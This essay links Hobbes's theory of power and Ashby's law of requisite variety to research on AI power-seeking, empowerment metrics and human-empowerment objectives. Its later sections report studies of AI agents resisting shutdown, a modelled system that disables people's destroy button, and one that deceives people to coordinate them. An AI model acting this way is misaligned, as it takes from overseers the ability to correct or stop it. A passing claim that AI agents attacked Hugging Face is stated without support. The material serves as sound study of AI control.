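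According to Hobbes, the greatest human power combines the powers of most people, united by consent in one person or assembly that can direct them all. A state has this kind of power. A faction also combines many people's strength, but its use depends on what each member wants. If each of a faction's ten members independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to take part in a plan, the chance that all ten take part is about 35 per cent. This is why Hobbes cared so much about having one will in charge. Similarly, in Bar-Yam's multiscale theory, the two people and the couch need coordination as well as enough possible movements.

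### Power as an excess over opposition

In an earlier book, *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes had described power as relative. One man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, so only the excess of one over the other counts, and equal opposing powers cancel out. If one team in a tug of war pulls with a force of 5,000 newtons and the other with 4,800, the rope moves as if the first team were pulling alone with 200. Teaching the losing team ten more ways to hold the rope makes no difference unless one of those ways lets the team pull harder.

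Ashby's inequality, V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R), is also a subtraction, but when a regulator's variety equals that of the disturbances, the bound allows it to hold a single outcome, which is complete success, whereas when two powers are equal in Hobbes's sense, neither side gets what it wants. Variety can't determine who wins a contest of strength, because Ashby's table already contains the result of every such contest. If a heater is too weak for a blizzard, the outcome in the cell for "blizzard" and "heater at full" is a cold room.

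The two accounts of power belong to different stages of Hobbes's thought. Field (2014) argues that his concept of political power changed between *The Elements of Law* and his later works because he came to see the problem that politics has to solve differently. He decided that it was not enough to defend the power a sovereign is authorised to use. A king may have the legal right to collect a tax and still be unable to collect it. The comparative account is useful for thinking about conflict, but it shouldn't be read as an elaboration of the definition in *Leviathan*.

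### The slogan in Hobbes's terms

The political scientist Vincent Ostrom used both Ashby and Hobbes. He and Elinor Ostrom drew on the law of requisite variety for principles of constitutional design, and his book *The Meaning of American Federalism* (Ostrom 1991) has a chapter on Hobbes's *Leviathan* and the logic of American federalism. *You Are Adapting More to Me Than I Am Adapting to You* also tries to connect power with cybernetics, but it starts from the philosopher Michel Foucault and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, and treats power as a relation distinct from control. Restating the slogan about control in Hobbes's terms is an interpretation of his texts, and none of these writers made it.

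The restated slogan is that a system is controlled by the part with the greater means to its ends against whatever opposes it, however many responses that part has. In a criminal trial without a jury, a barrister can make thousands of different speeches, while the judge can only find the defendant guilty or not guilty. The original slogan would make the barrister the controlling part. But the judge decides whether the defendant goes to prison, because police and prison officers will act on the verdict, which depends very little on the judge's own strength. The barrister has power too, since eloquence may change the verdict, but that power works only through the judge.

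A large repertoire can be a sign of less power. A servant who can cook, drive, mend clothes and keep accounts may need all these skills to satisfy an employer who gives the same few orders every day. The servant does most of the adapting. Hobbes counts having servants as power, and the servants' abilities add to the employer's power as long as the servants obey.

Some writing on AI stays closer to the original slogan. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that one way to think about power is as the number of options an agent has, and that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". More options help an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want, but counting them gives every option equal weight. A person with £1 in a shop that sells ten thousand cheap items has ten thousand options, and a person with £200,000 set aside for one particular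 house has one or two. Which of them has more power depends on whether they want a cheap item or a house.

Hobbes also explains why people seek power. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, he attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". Sometimes the cause is greed, but people also can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they acquire more, because somebody else may take it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* examines AI systems that try to gain and keep power in ways their designers didn't intend, because of a problem with their objectives. It points out that systems with good objectives would also have reasons to acquire some kinds of power, though their objectives could specify which kinds are acceptable. Hobbes's explanation applies to an AI system only if it has lasting goals and something to lose, so it doesn't apply to a program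 that translates a letter and then stops.

### What the restatement gains and loses

The restatement includes factors that the number of responses leaves out. One is each side's goals, so a taxi passenger can be in control of the destination while the driver is in control of the car's position in its lane. It also includes resources such as money, weapons and loyal helpers, and the possibility of resistance. In Ashby's example, the frost does not react when the heater comes on, but a trade union may call a strike when an employer cuts wages, and the employer may then hire other workers.

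Recasting the law in terms of Hobbes's definition of power leaves nothing to prove. Ashby could derive a minimum number of outcomes from the entries in a table, but Hobbes's definition provides no such table and no common unit for adding a fortune to a friendship. If people have 100 responses to a million disturbances, we can at least use c ≥ m / (k × a) to work out what k and a would have to be. Hobbes's definition gives us no way to compare the power of people who control the electricity supply with that of an AI system that has their passwords.

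The restatement can also become true by definition, which is a version of Dewhurst's objection to requisite variety. The United States had far more money and aircraft than North Vietnam, yet it failed to save South Vietnam. Someone could defend the restated slogan by citing North Vietnam's victory as the only evidence that it must have had more power of the relevant kind, such as patience or popular support.

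The solution, as with variety, is to count before the result is known. Hobbes's list of particular powers suggests what to count, such as money, followers and weapons. Predictions made from these counts will sometimes be wrong, so the restated slogan becomes a rough generalisation, like the claim that richer football clubs win more matches. The slogan is therefore either true by definition or a generalisation with exceptions, and neither version can replace Ashby's theorem, which has no exceptions but covers much less.

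### Power to do things and power over others

Hobbes's definition of power in *Leviathan* covers a farmer alone on an island who has the means to grow everything he wants, even though he has no power over anybody. A sovereign has a more specific kind of power, which is power over other people. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, separates "power to", roughly the ability to do things, from "power over", a relation in which one party can get another to do what they otherwise wouldn't. He concentrates on power over because he thinks questions about power to are mostly about who should get which benefits.

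Lazar describes three ways for Alice to exercise power over Bob, whose firm competes with hers. She can affect his interests directly by breaking his arm. She can change his options by threatening to have it broken if he doesn't reveal his firm's secrets. Or she can change his beliefs and desires, perhaps by showing him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society. Ashby's outcome table helps distinguish the last two. The threat changes the outcomes in Bob's table, because keeping silent now leads to a broken arm. The evidence doesn't change the outcomes, but it changes which of them Bob finds acceptable. Alice doesn't need more responses than Bob in either case.

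AI systems already affect people in these ways. A program that refuses to generate pictures of celebrities removes an option from millions of users at once, and a social media feed can influence what people believe. Small effects can matter when they reach many people. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly split between two candidates, and a system persuades one in 500 of the second candidate's supporters to switch. The first candidate then wins by 20,000 votes, although only 10,000 people changed their minds. Lazar therefore judges power by its degree, how much of a person's life it covers, and its concentration, meaning how many people one party has power over.

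It is harder to say who holds this power. If a developer writes the rules and the program applies them, the developer holds it. Lazar thinks that a system very likely has power over people itself if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and isn't under the effective control of another agent. He regards chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. Although their developers can retrain or withdraw them, Lazar argues that a system can learn its own behaviour and operate too fast and too widely for its developers to control it effectively.

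Lazar's test is reasonable for deciding who is responsible when an AI system affects people, but it can't be used to explain why people would lose control of one. Under the test, a system counts as powerful partly because nobody controls it, so it would be circular to say that nobody controls it because it is powerful. Anyone arguing that people will lose control has to identify the system's means independently, such as its access to money, computers or human helpers.

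People can also lose power to do things without anyone gaining power over them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises three ways Bales (2024) thinks AI could disempower humanity. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems rather than people mainly determine humanity's future. Incapacitation is close to a loss of power as *Leviathan* defines it. If automated fraud made online payments so unreliable that shops stopped taking them, customers would have fewer means to buy what they wanted, even though no AI system would be giving them orders.

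The opposite combination is also possible. A small business might use an AI system to write its contracts, answer its customers and keep its accounts. Its power to do things has grown, because it can now do much more than before. But if it has also dismissed everyone who knew how to do this work, the system's supplier has gained power over it, because the business can't easily refuse a higher price.

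### One sovereign and millions of subjects

Hobbes's sovereign is a good test of the original slogan, that the side with the most responses always has control. Monarchs have governed countries of far more than a million people, although the slogan implies that the subjects would control the monarch. If each of a million subjects can do one of ten things on a given day, their joint behaviour has a variety of about 3.3 million bits. No monarch could give that many bits of orders in a day, and Ashby calculated that his general could dictate only 360,000.

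One reason is that a sovereign doesn't try to determine everything subjects do. A law against theft forbids countless acts but leaves people free to decide what to have for dinner. Hobbes held that subjects are at liberty wherever the law sets no rule. In Ashby's terms, the acceptable set is very large, and a single prohibition can apply to many rows of the table. A ruler who wanted to choose every subject's dinner would face a much harder task.

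Hobbes's subjects obey partly because they have agreed with one another to authorise a sovereign, which means that each accepts the sovereign's acts as his own. Officials and soldiers can then act in the sovereign's name, and most people keep most laws without anyone watching them. *Part II* of *Leviathan* adds that the commonwealth can act only through its representative, the sovereign. The civil laws don't bind the sovereign, because whoever can repeal a law can escape it. Authorisation gives the sovereign control but doesn't guarantee that subjects will like how the sovereign uses it.

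Obedience also lets the sovereign combine people's strength. The sovereign is stronger than any one subject because most of the others are on the sovereign's side. Suppose a country of a million people has 20,000 officers, and 1,000 people are breaking the law at any time, so there are 20 officers for each lawbreaker. If half the population refuses to obey, each officer faces 25 people, and some of the officers may be among those refusing. The sovereign's power therefore depends on disobedience being rare or badly organised.

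Hobbes thought agreement needed fear as well. He wrote in *Leviathan* (Renascence Editions) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". A simple game shows why. Two people each choose to cooperate or defect, and the table gives one person's reward. The first two rows are the prisoner's dilemma, with rewards from *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019). The fine in the last row is added for illustration.

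| Choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |
| Defect and pay a fine of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without the fine, each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. With the fine, each does better by cooperating. The sovereign needs only one response, which works against every defector, but it has to catch them. If it catches only half, the average fine is 1, and defecting is as good as cooperating.

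Long's own view is that life without government resembles a different game, the stag hunt, in which a person who expects the others to cooperate already does best by cooperating. The sovereign then helps mainly by assuring people that defectors will be punished, so they can stop worrying about being the only one to cooperate.

Long, then an undergraduate at Harvard, also tested Hobbes's ideas on computer programs. His programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. He modified them to account for how their opponents were learning and to hold majority votes, which could establish a sovereign that changed the rewards. The modified programs learned to cooperate in a game modelled on Hobbes's state of nature. The experiment is an early application of Hobbes to AI, but it offers little evidence of how a ruler would get power over agents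 that could resist, because the game's rules gave the sovereign its power over rewards.

A real sovereign also needs to know what is happening. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay on how AI might change government, cites a study of the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. They found that railways and the telegraph made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials, and that this was an important reason for the bureaucracy's growth. In Ashby's terms, the capacity of the channel from the provinces to the capital limited how much government was possible. The essay predicts that AI will make monitoring even cheaper. It also predicts that AI will weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because private organisations adopt it faster and face fewer legal limits on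 surveillance. This second prediction depends on governments being slow to adapt.

The sovereign is therefore a counterexample to the original slogan, but is consistent with Ashby's theorem because the sovereign accepts many outcomes and other people do most of the regulating.

### Which of these could work between people and AI systems?

Authorisation in Hobbes's sense requires subjects who can make agreements. He thought nobody could make a covenant with an animal, because animals don't understand speech. Current AI systems can discuss the terms of an agreement in detail, so this objection is weaker for them. They may still break an agreement, but Hobbes didn't expect people to keep theirs without the threat of force either.

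Training may provide the practical benefit of authorisation without any agreement. A sovereign gains most from subjects who obey when nobody is watching, and developers try to produce AI systems that do the same. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* distinguishes two standards for such a system. Under the stricter one, no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. Under the weaker one, no input it will actually receive would do so. A system that meets the weaker standard is like a subject who is loyal in every situation that actually arises, which is enough for control as long as people can predict those situations.

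People could also make the mistake of authorising an AI system to rule them. If a government let a system make binding decisions for everyone, including decisions about when anyone could overrule it, the system would have something like the legal position of Hobbes's sovereign. A company that lets a system pay invoices up to £1,000 does not give it that position, because the company can withdraw the permission at any time.

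People's largest advantage over AI systems may be their combined strength. AI systems need electricity, chips and buildings, all of which people own and operate. But those people don't have a single will. Power companies, cloud providers, AI developers and governments are closer to what Hobbes called a faction, whose strength depends on what each member wants. Any of them may want somebody else to bear the cost of stopping a profitable system.

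Hobbes would have given the decision to one authority. *Polycentricity* (Ostrom, 1972) studies an alternative in metropolitan government, where many bodies act independently and adjust to one another under general rules. How well several overseers work depends heavily on the rules. Suppose three bodies monitor an AI system, and each independently recognises a dangerous situation 90 per cent of the time. If any one of them can stop the system, they will fail to stop it in 0.1 per cent of dangerous situations. If all three have to agree, they will fail in 27 per cent. But the first rule will cause more unnecessary stops.

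AI systems can combine their strength too, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Systems may also gain human allies by the means Hobbes lists. A system that made its owners rich, or persuaded its users to trust it, would have people who wanted to keep it running. A serious conflict might then have people and AI systems on both sides, so counting the responses of "humanity" and "AI" would not describe either side.

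Fear of punishment is the least certain of the three to carry over to AI systems. Besides the usual conditions for deterrence, it requires that the system can't permanently secure what it values by acting first. Hobbes's subjects nearly all fear death, so a sovereign can threaten them without knowing much about each one. People can't assume that AI systems have any such fear. Developers can use penalties during training, as Long's sovereign did with its programs, but these penalties change how a system behaves later without the system having to fear them.

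All three also depend on nobody being strong enough to be safe alone, which Hobbes thought was true of people. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he argues from the rough equality of human abilities. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, and someone who owns a good piece of land can expect others to come "with forces united" to take it. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept a common authority. An AI system that people could still defeat by acting together would be in a similar position, if it had goals it could pursue more safely by cooperating.

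A system that no coalition of people could defeat would have no such reason. Hobbes considered this kind of power in chapter 31, in discussing God's rule over the world. He wrote that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes's method of control therefore has to be in place while people's combined means still exceed the system's. *Leviathan* gives no way to tell how long that will be, since it has no measure of power that could show one side gaining on the other.

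## Can power in this sense be measured for people and AI systems?

Researchers have proposed several measures of power that a computer can calculate, at least in a small simulated world. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. POWER measures how well an agent could achieve a wide range of goals. A third measure covers the power of people, and researchers have proposed that AI systems should try to increase that power.

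### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later states:

empowerment = max I(A;S),

where A is the action, S is the later state, and the maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions.

Suppose an agent has ten actions that all lead to one state. Someone who sees that state learns nothing about which action the agent took, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. A second agent has only two actions, but they lead reliably to two different states, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If each action works as intended only 89 per cent of the time, and otherwise has the other's effect, this noise reduces the second agent's empowerment to about half a bit. Counting actions would rank the first agent far above the second in either case.

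When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can choose between. On a mild night, the heater from the outcome table can bring the living room to 19, 24 or 29°C, which gives 1.58 bits. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) states that the capacity gives the maximum number of controls that an observer could tell apart by their results. Ashby's V(R) counts responses whether or not their results differ.

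Empowerment is closer to what Ashby called control than to regulation. A good regulator reduces the variety of outcomes, while high empowerment means that an agent could produce many. Ashby's table of three disturbances, three responses and three outcomes shows how regulation can increase a person's empowerment. If the disturbances are equally likely and the person picks a response without seeing which has occurred, each outcome follows a third of the time whatever the person picks, so the person has 0 bits of empowerment. If a regulator sees the disturbance and picks the response that produces the outcome the person wants, the same three responses let the person get any of the three outcomes, which is 1.58 bits.

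Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, found the same effect of information in a simulated maze. Cheese lies at one end and an electric shock at the other, and a cue elsewhere shows which is where. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue. Before it sees the cue, going left and going right have the same expected results, so they count as one action and empowerment is 1 bit. After it sees the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, and empowerment rises to 1.58 bits. An agent that goes left or right first can't get out, and its empowerment falls to zero.

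These figures depend on what counts as a different result. A standard version of the maze also records the agent's position, which gives 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues had to build a simpler maze to see the effect. Anyone comparing the empowerment of a person and an AI system would also have to decide what counts as a different result for both, as with Ashby's semaphore.

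Empowerment also measures only what an agent could do. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that an agent can calculate it without carrying out any of the actions. In an example that Wilson and colleagues take from Polani, a footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one choice worth making. If we counted only the actions the player might actually take, empowerment would be almost zero when the player was best placed to score.

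The definition does not account for Hobbes's "apparent Good". The prisoner with the key to the exit, who can leave or stay, has 1 bit of power, while the one with a hundred keys to other doors has 6.6 bits.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that physical constraints work on agents with no empowerment, but that governing highly empowered agents requires influencing their preferences. A maze with three actions is weak evidence for this. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of an agent's body and surroundings together, which implies that people can lower it by changing the surroundings. For the AI system that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps, withdrawing permission for five of the actions lowers the upper limit on empowerment from 33.2 to 23.2 bits, whatever its preferences.

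### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, brought goals into the measure. They write POWER in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function, which gives every state a number, stands for a goal. Let V(s) be the most reward that an agent in state s could expect in total, with each step's reward worth γ times as much as the step before, where γ is between 0 and 1. Then

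POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for the present state and the average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The subtraction removes a reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction turns a total into an average per step.

For example, let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in will choose the one with the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. Each further option adds less, and with ten states to choose from, POWER is 10/11. An option also adds less if the agent can't stay there. If the second of two states sends the agent straight back to the first, POWER lies between 1/2 and 2/3, though empowerment over a single step is 1 bit whether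 or not the agent can stay in the second state.

An action seeks power, in this theory, if it leads on average to states with higher POWER. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, such actions are optimal for most reward functions. The idea behind the proof is to swap rewards between states. Suppose one action shuts the agent down permanently and the other leads to three states, any of which it can stay in. If four different rewards are assigned to the four final states in every possible order, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the orders. In the other three quarters, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward does best to stay on. With 99 states to stay in, it does best to stay on in 99 per cent of the orders.

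The theorem does not assume that AI systems have a human-like desire to survive. However, it applies to agents that choose perfectly, and Turner and colleagues left extending it to trained systems for later work. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended the result to many imperfect decision-making methods, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. He concluded that because most goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction.

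Moving from "most reward functions" to "very probably" also requires knowing which goals training produces. Developers don't draw goals at random, and a system trained to accept shutdown could be one of the exceptions. Turner and colleagues show that POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals: the shutdown state has the highest POWER if the distribution contains only the goal of being in that state. The theorem is more worrying if training often fails in unpredictable ways, because the resulting goals may then be more like random draws.

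POWER is closer than empowerment to Hobbes's definition, because it counts an option only if that option helps with some goal. But an average over a thousand goals gives little weight to the prisoner's goal of getting out. Someone who knew that goal could put all the weight on it, and the right key would then count for more than the hundred others.

### An objective built on human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system should increase people's power without guessing what any particular person wants. For each goal a person might have, they define a capability, C. This is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried, given how the AI system and other people behave, with a deduction for delay. The person's individual power is

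I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …),

with one term for each possible goal. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2.

The table compares the three measures when an agent acts once and stays in the resulting state. Each state is one possible goal, and the rewards for POWER are again random numbers between 0 and 1.

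| Situation | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actions, all with the same result | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Two actions, but a coin toss decides between two results | 0 bits | 0.50 | −1 bit |
| Two actions that each work 89% of the time | 0.50 bits | 0.63 | 0.66 bits |
| Two reliable actions with different results | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Ten reliable actions with different results | 3.32 bits | 0.91 | 3.32 bits |

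Heitzig and Potham normally include a goal that the person has already attained, which prevents negative values. The table leaves it out.

The measures agree on much here, but they can differ. Suppose a lift serves four floors and has four working buttons, giving a passenger 2 bits by either bit measure. An engineer replaces the buttons with a panel that can set the lift's lamp to any of a thousand colours but cannot move the lift. Empowerment rises to almost 10 bits, though the passenger can no longer reach another floor. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an AI assistant maximising empowerment can prefer the equivalent of the lamp panel.

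They also studied goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. Goal revelation is never greater than empowerment. Suppose the engineer rewires the lift so that each button sends it one floor too high, and the top button sends it to the bottom. If passengers keep pressing the button for the floor they want, an observer who knows the wiring can infer their goal, but no passenger reaches the right floor. This failure depends on passengers not adapting, because one who learned the wiring could reach the right floor by pressing a different button.

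In simulations of random one-step environments, the scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that maximising any of them would be safe.

Their work does suggest a way to monitor a deployed system. If people succeed with probability p where chance alone would succeed with probability q, the minimum goal revelation is

p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

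If lift passengers reach the right floor 90 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, their power over the lift is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. A company could estimate both rates from its records, but it would need a way to tell whether people had got what they wanted.

### Inequality and human limits

Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers into a total for everyone:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …),

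where I₁, I₂ and so on are the powers of different people and ξ sets how much inequality matters. Take ξ = 1. If one person has 4 bits and another has none, P is about −0.09. If each has 2 bits, P is 1, so the equal division scores much higher.

The formula weights the loss of a person's last bit of choice especially heavily. With ξ = 2, taking one person from 1 bit to 0 lowers P even if three others go from 1 bit to any finite number of bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it on the grounds of minimal individual rights. P also falls whenever the population gains a person with less than unlimited power, because the sum gains another term. A system guided by P therefore needs a separate rule about population. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems to arise when people apply their method on a large scale.

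The full objective also covers the future. It gives more weight to the near future than to the distant future and favours arrangements in which human power is steady and certain. The AI system chooses actions with higher scores more often, but not always, in case the formula leaves out something important about power.

Because C depends on a model of how people behave, the measure can allow for their mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, an AI system decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. A system maximising empowerment would offer as many as possible. Theirs would offer about

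(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β is higher for people who choose more accurately. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. But a person with this β picks the right one from a menu of 19 only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent from a menu of five. The longer menu has 2.4 bits of individual power and the shorter one 1.8, so the formula favours a menu from which the person gets the wrong thing nearly half the time. Many people would prefer the shorter one.

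Asking for confirmation can raise a person's capability. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. If the system acts on the first answer, the person's capability is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the answers conflict, capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, so one confirmation is best.

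### Side effects of the objective

Heitzig and Potham derived the formulas from stated requirements, for example that adding an unreachable goal should leave a person's power unchanged. They proved results about a few simplified situations. Their other predictions, including that the system would follow social norms and divide resources fairly, are hypotheses they have not formally analyzed, and the paper contains no tests with people. They call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

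Some of the side effects they describe concern control of the AI system. In one model, people have a button that pauses the system and another that destroys it, and the system decides whether each button works. It usually disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they used it. In a numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the system running and 90 without it. The system leaves the pause button working only if the chance that the person will press it at any step is below about one in eleven. It therefore disables the button when people would use it often, even though a many-to-one response such as a switch is most valuable when they have reason to do so.

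The system might also deceive people. In a stag hunt, where people cooperate only if they expect others to, it could increase everyone's chance of success by falsely assuring them that the others will cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between people's beliefs about one another and the system's predictions. The system might also gain more power than it gives people. If it did research that only it could understand, people would benefit from some of the results, but the system could use all of them. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's own power rises.

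### Comparing people with an AI system

A person's empowerment can depend on what an AI system does, so subtracting the person's score from the system's doesn't show which of them would prevail. Suppose each has an identical switch that can turn the same light on or off. If the system leaves its switch alone, the person has 1 bit of empowerment over the light. If the system chooses at random whether to flip its switch just as the person acts, the person has 0 bits. If it waits for the person to act and then turns the light on or off regardless of what the person did, the system has 1 bit and the person has 0.

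*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the formula for a single agent doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. Heitzig and Potham, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, assume a particular policy for the AI system and then score the person. Measuring power as an excess over opposition, the sense Hobbes used in *The Elements of Law*, would instead mean finding how often each side could reach a goal while the other did its best to prevent it.

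A gain for the AI system also needn't be a loss for people. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich while patients become more able to live as they want. Both gain power to do things. Power over others is different, because people are disempowered to the extent that someone else has illegitimate power over them. An argument that AI systems will disempower people by becoming powerful therefore also has to show that their power to do things will lead to power over people.

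Bales considers several ways to supply that step. A system might take resources that people need, or control people to stop them from interfering. He thinks severe losses are most plausible if a system's goals cover long periods and large scales, so that it always has a use for more resources. Even then, it might gain more from trading with people than from using force. A system capable enough not to fear people or need their labour would have little reason to control them, but it might still take what they need. None of these outcomes follows from a high score for empowerment or POWER.

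The human-power objective is best suited to detecting incapacitation, because it measures what people are able to achieve. It may not detect the loss of collective influence, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. Bales imagines people living well on Earth while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy. In a more ordinary case, an AI system might choose a government instead of ten million voters. Each voter's power would hardly change, because one vote almost never decides an election, but together the voters would lose the ability to remove a government. Heitzig and Potham mention that the power of groups could also be measured, but their main formula covers only individuals.

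### Power that depends on the AI system

By this measure, people can have a great deal of power because an AI system helps them. Suppose a person has 10 bits of power while the system works, enough to choose reliably among 1,024 goals, but only 2 bits, or four goals, if it stops. Under a second arrangement, the person keeps more of their own skills and equipment, and has 8 bits with the system and 6 without it. An objective based on the assumption that the system will always work scores the first arrangement higher.

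Heitzig and Potham suggest building a chance of failure into the system's model of the world. For a single period, with the settings for inequality and uncertainty at 1, the objective becomes the negative logarithm of the average of 2^(−I). If the chance of failure is 1 per cent, the first arrangement still scores higher, at 8.2 to 8.0. At 2 per cent the second scores higher, at 7.9 to 7.4. A failure rate that somebody has to estimate can therefore determine whether the system encourages dependence. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a version in which the system assumes that it might become corrupted and start reducing people's power. Both additions are optional, and they have not tested either.

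Even if a system never failed, the question of who is in control would remain. In Ashby's terms, people would control much of their lives, because they could set many targets, such as where to live or what to build, and the system would help them succeed. But they would not control the system, because its own target would be the formula and it would decide whether they could pause it.

Bales's account of domination helps explain what is missing. On one view he discusses, a party that could use its power against others' interests dominates them even if it never uses that power. On another, power used for people's benefit need not be domination, as when a team has agreed to follow an honourable coach's instructions. An AI system that faithfully increased human power might not dominate people on the second view, but it would on the first if they had no way to hold it to that policy.

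Heitzig and Potham's measure does not distinguish between a person whose AI system could withdraw its help tomorrow and one whose system could not, as long as the model predicts that both systems will keep helping. A stricter measure could take the lowest power a person would have under any policy open to the AI system. In the example of the two arrangements, this measure would give 2 bits for the first and 6 for the second if the worst the system could do was withdraw its help.
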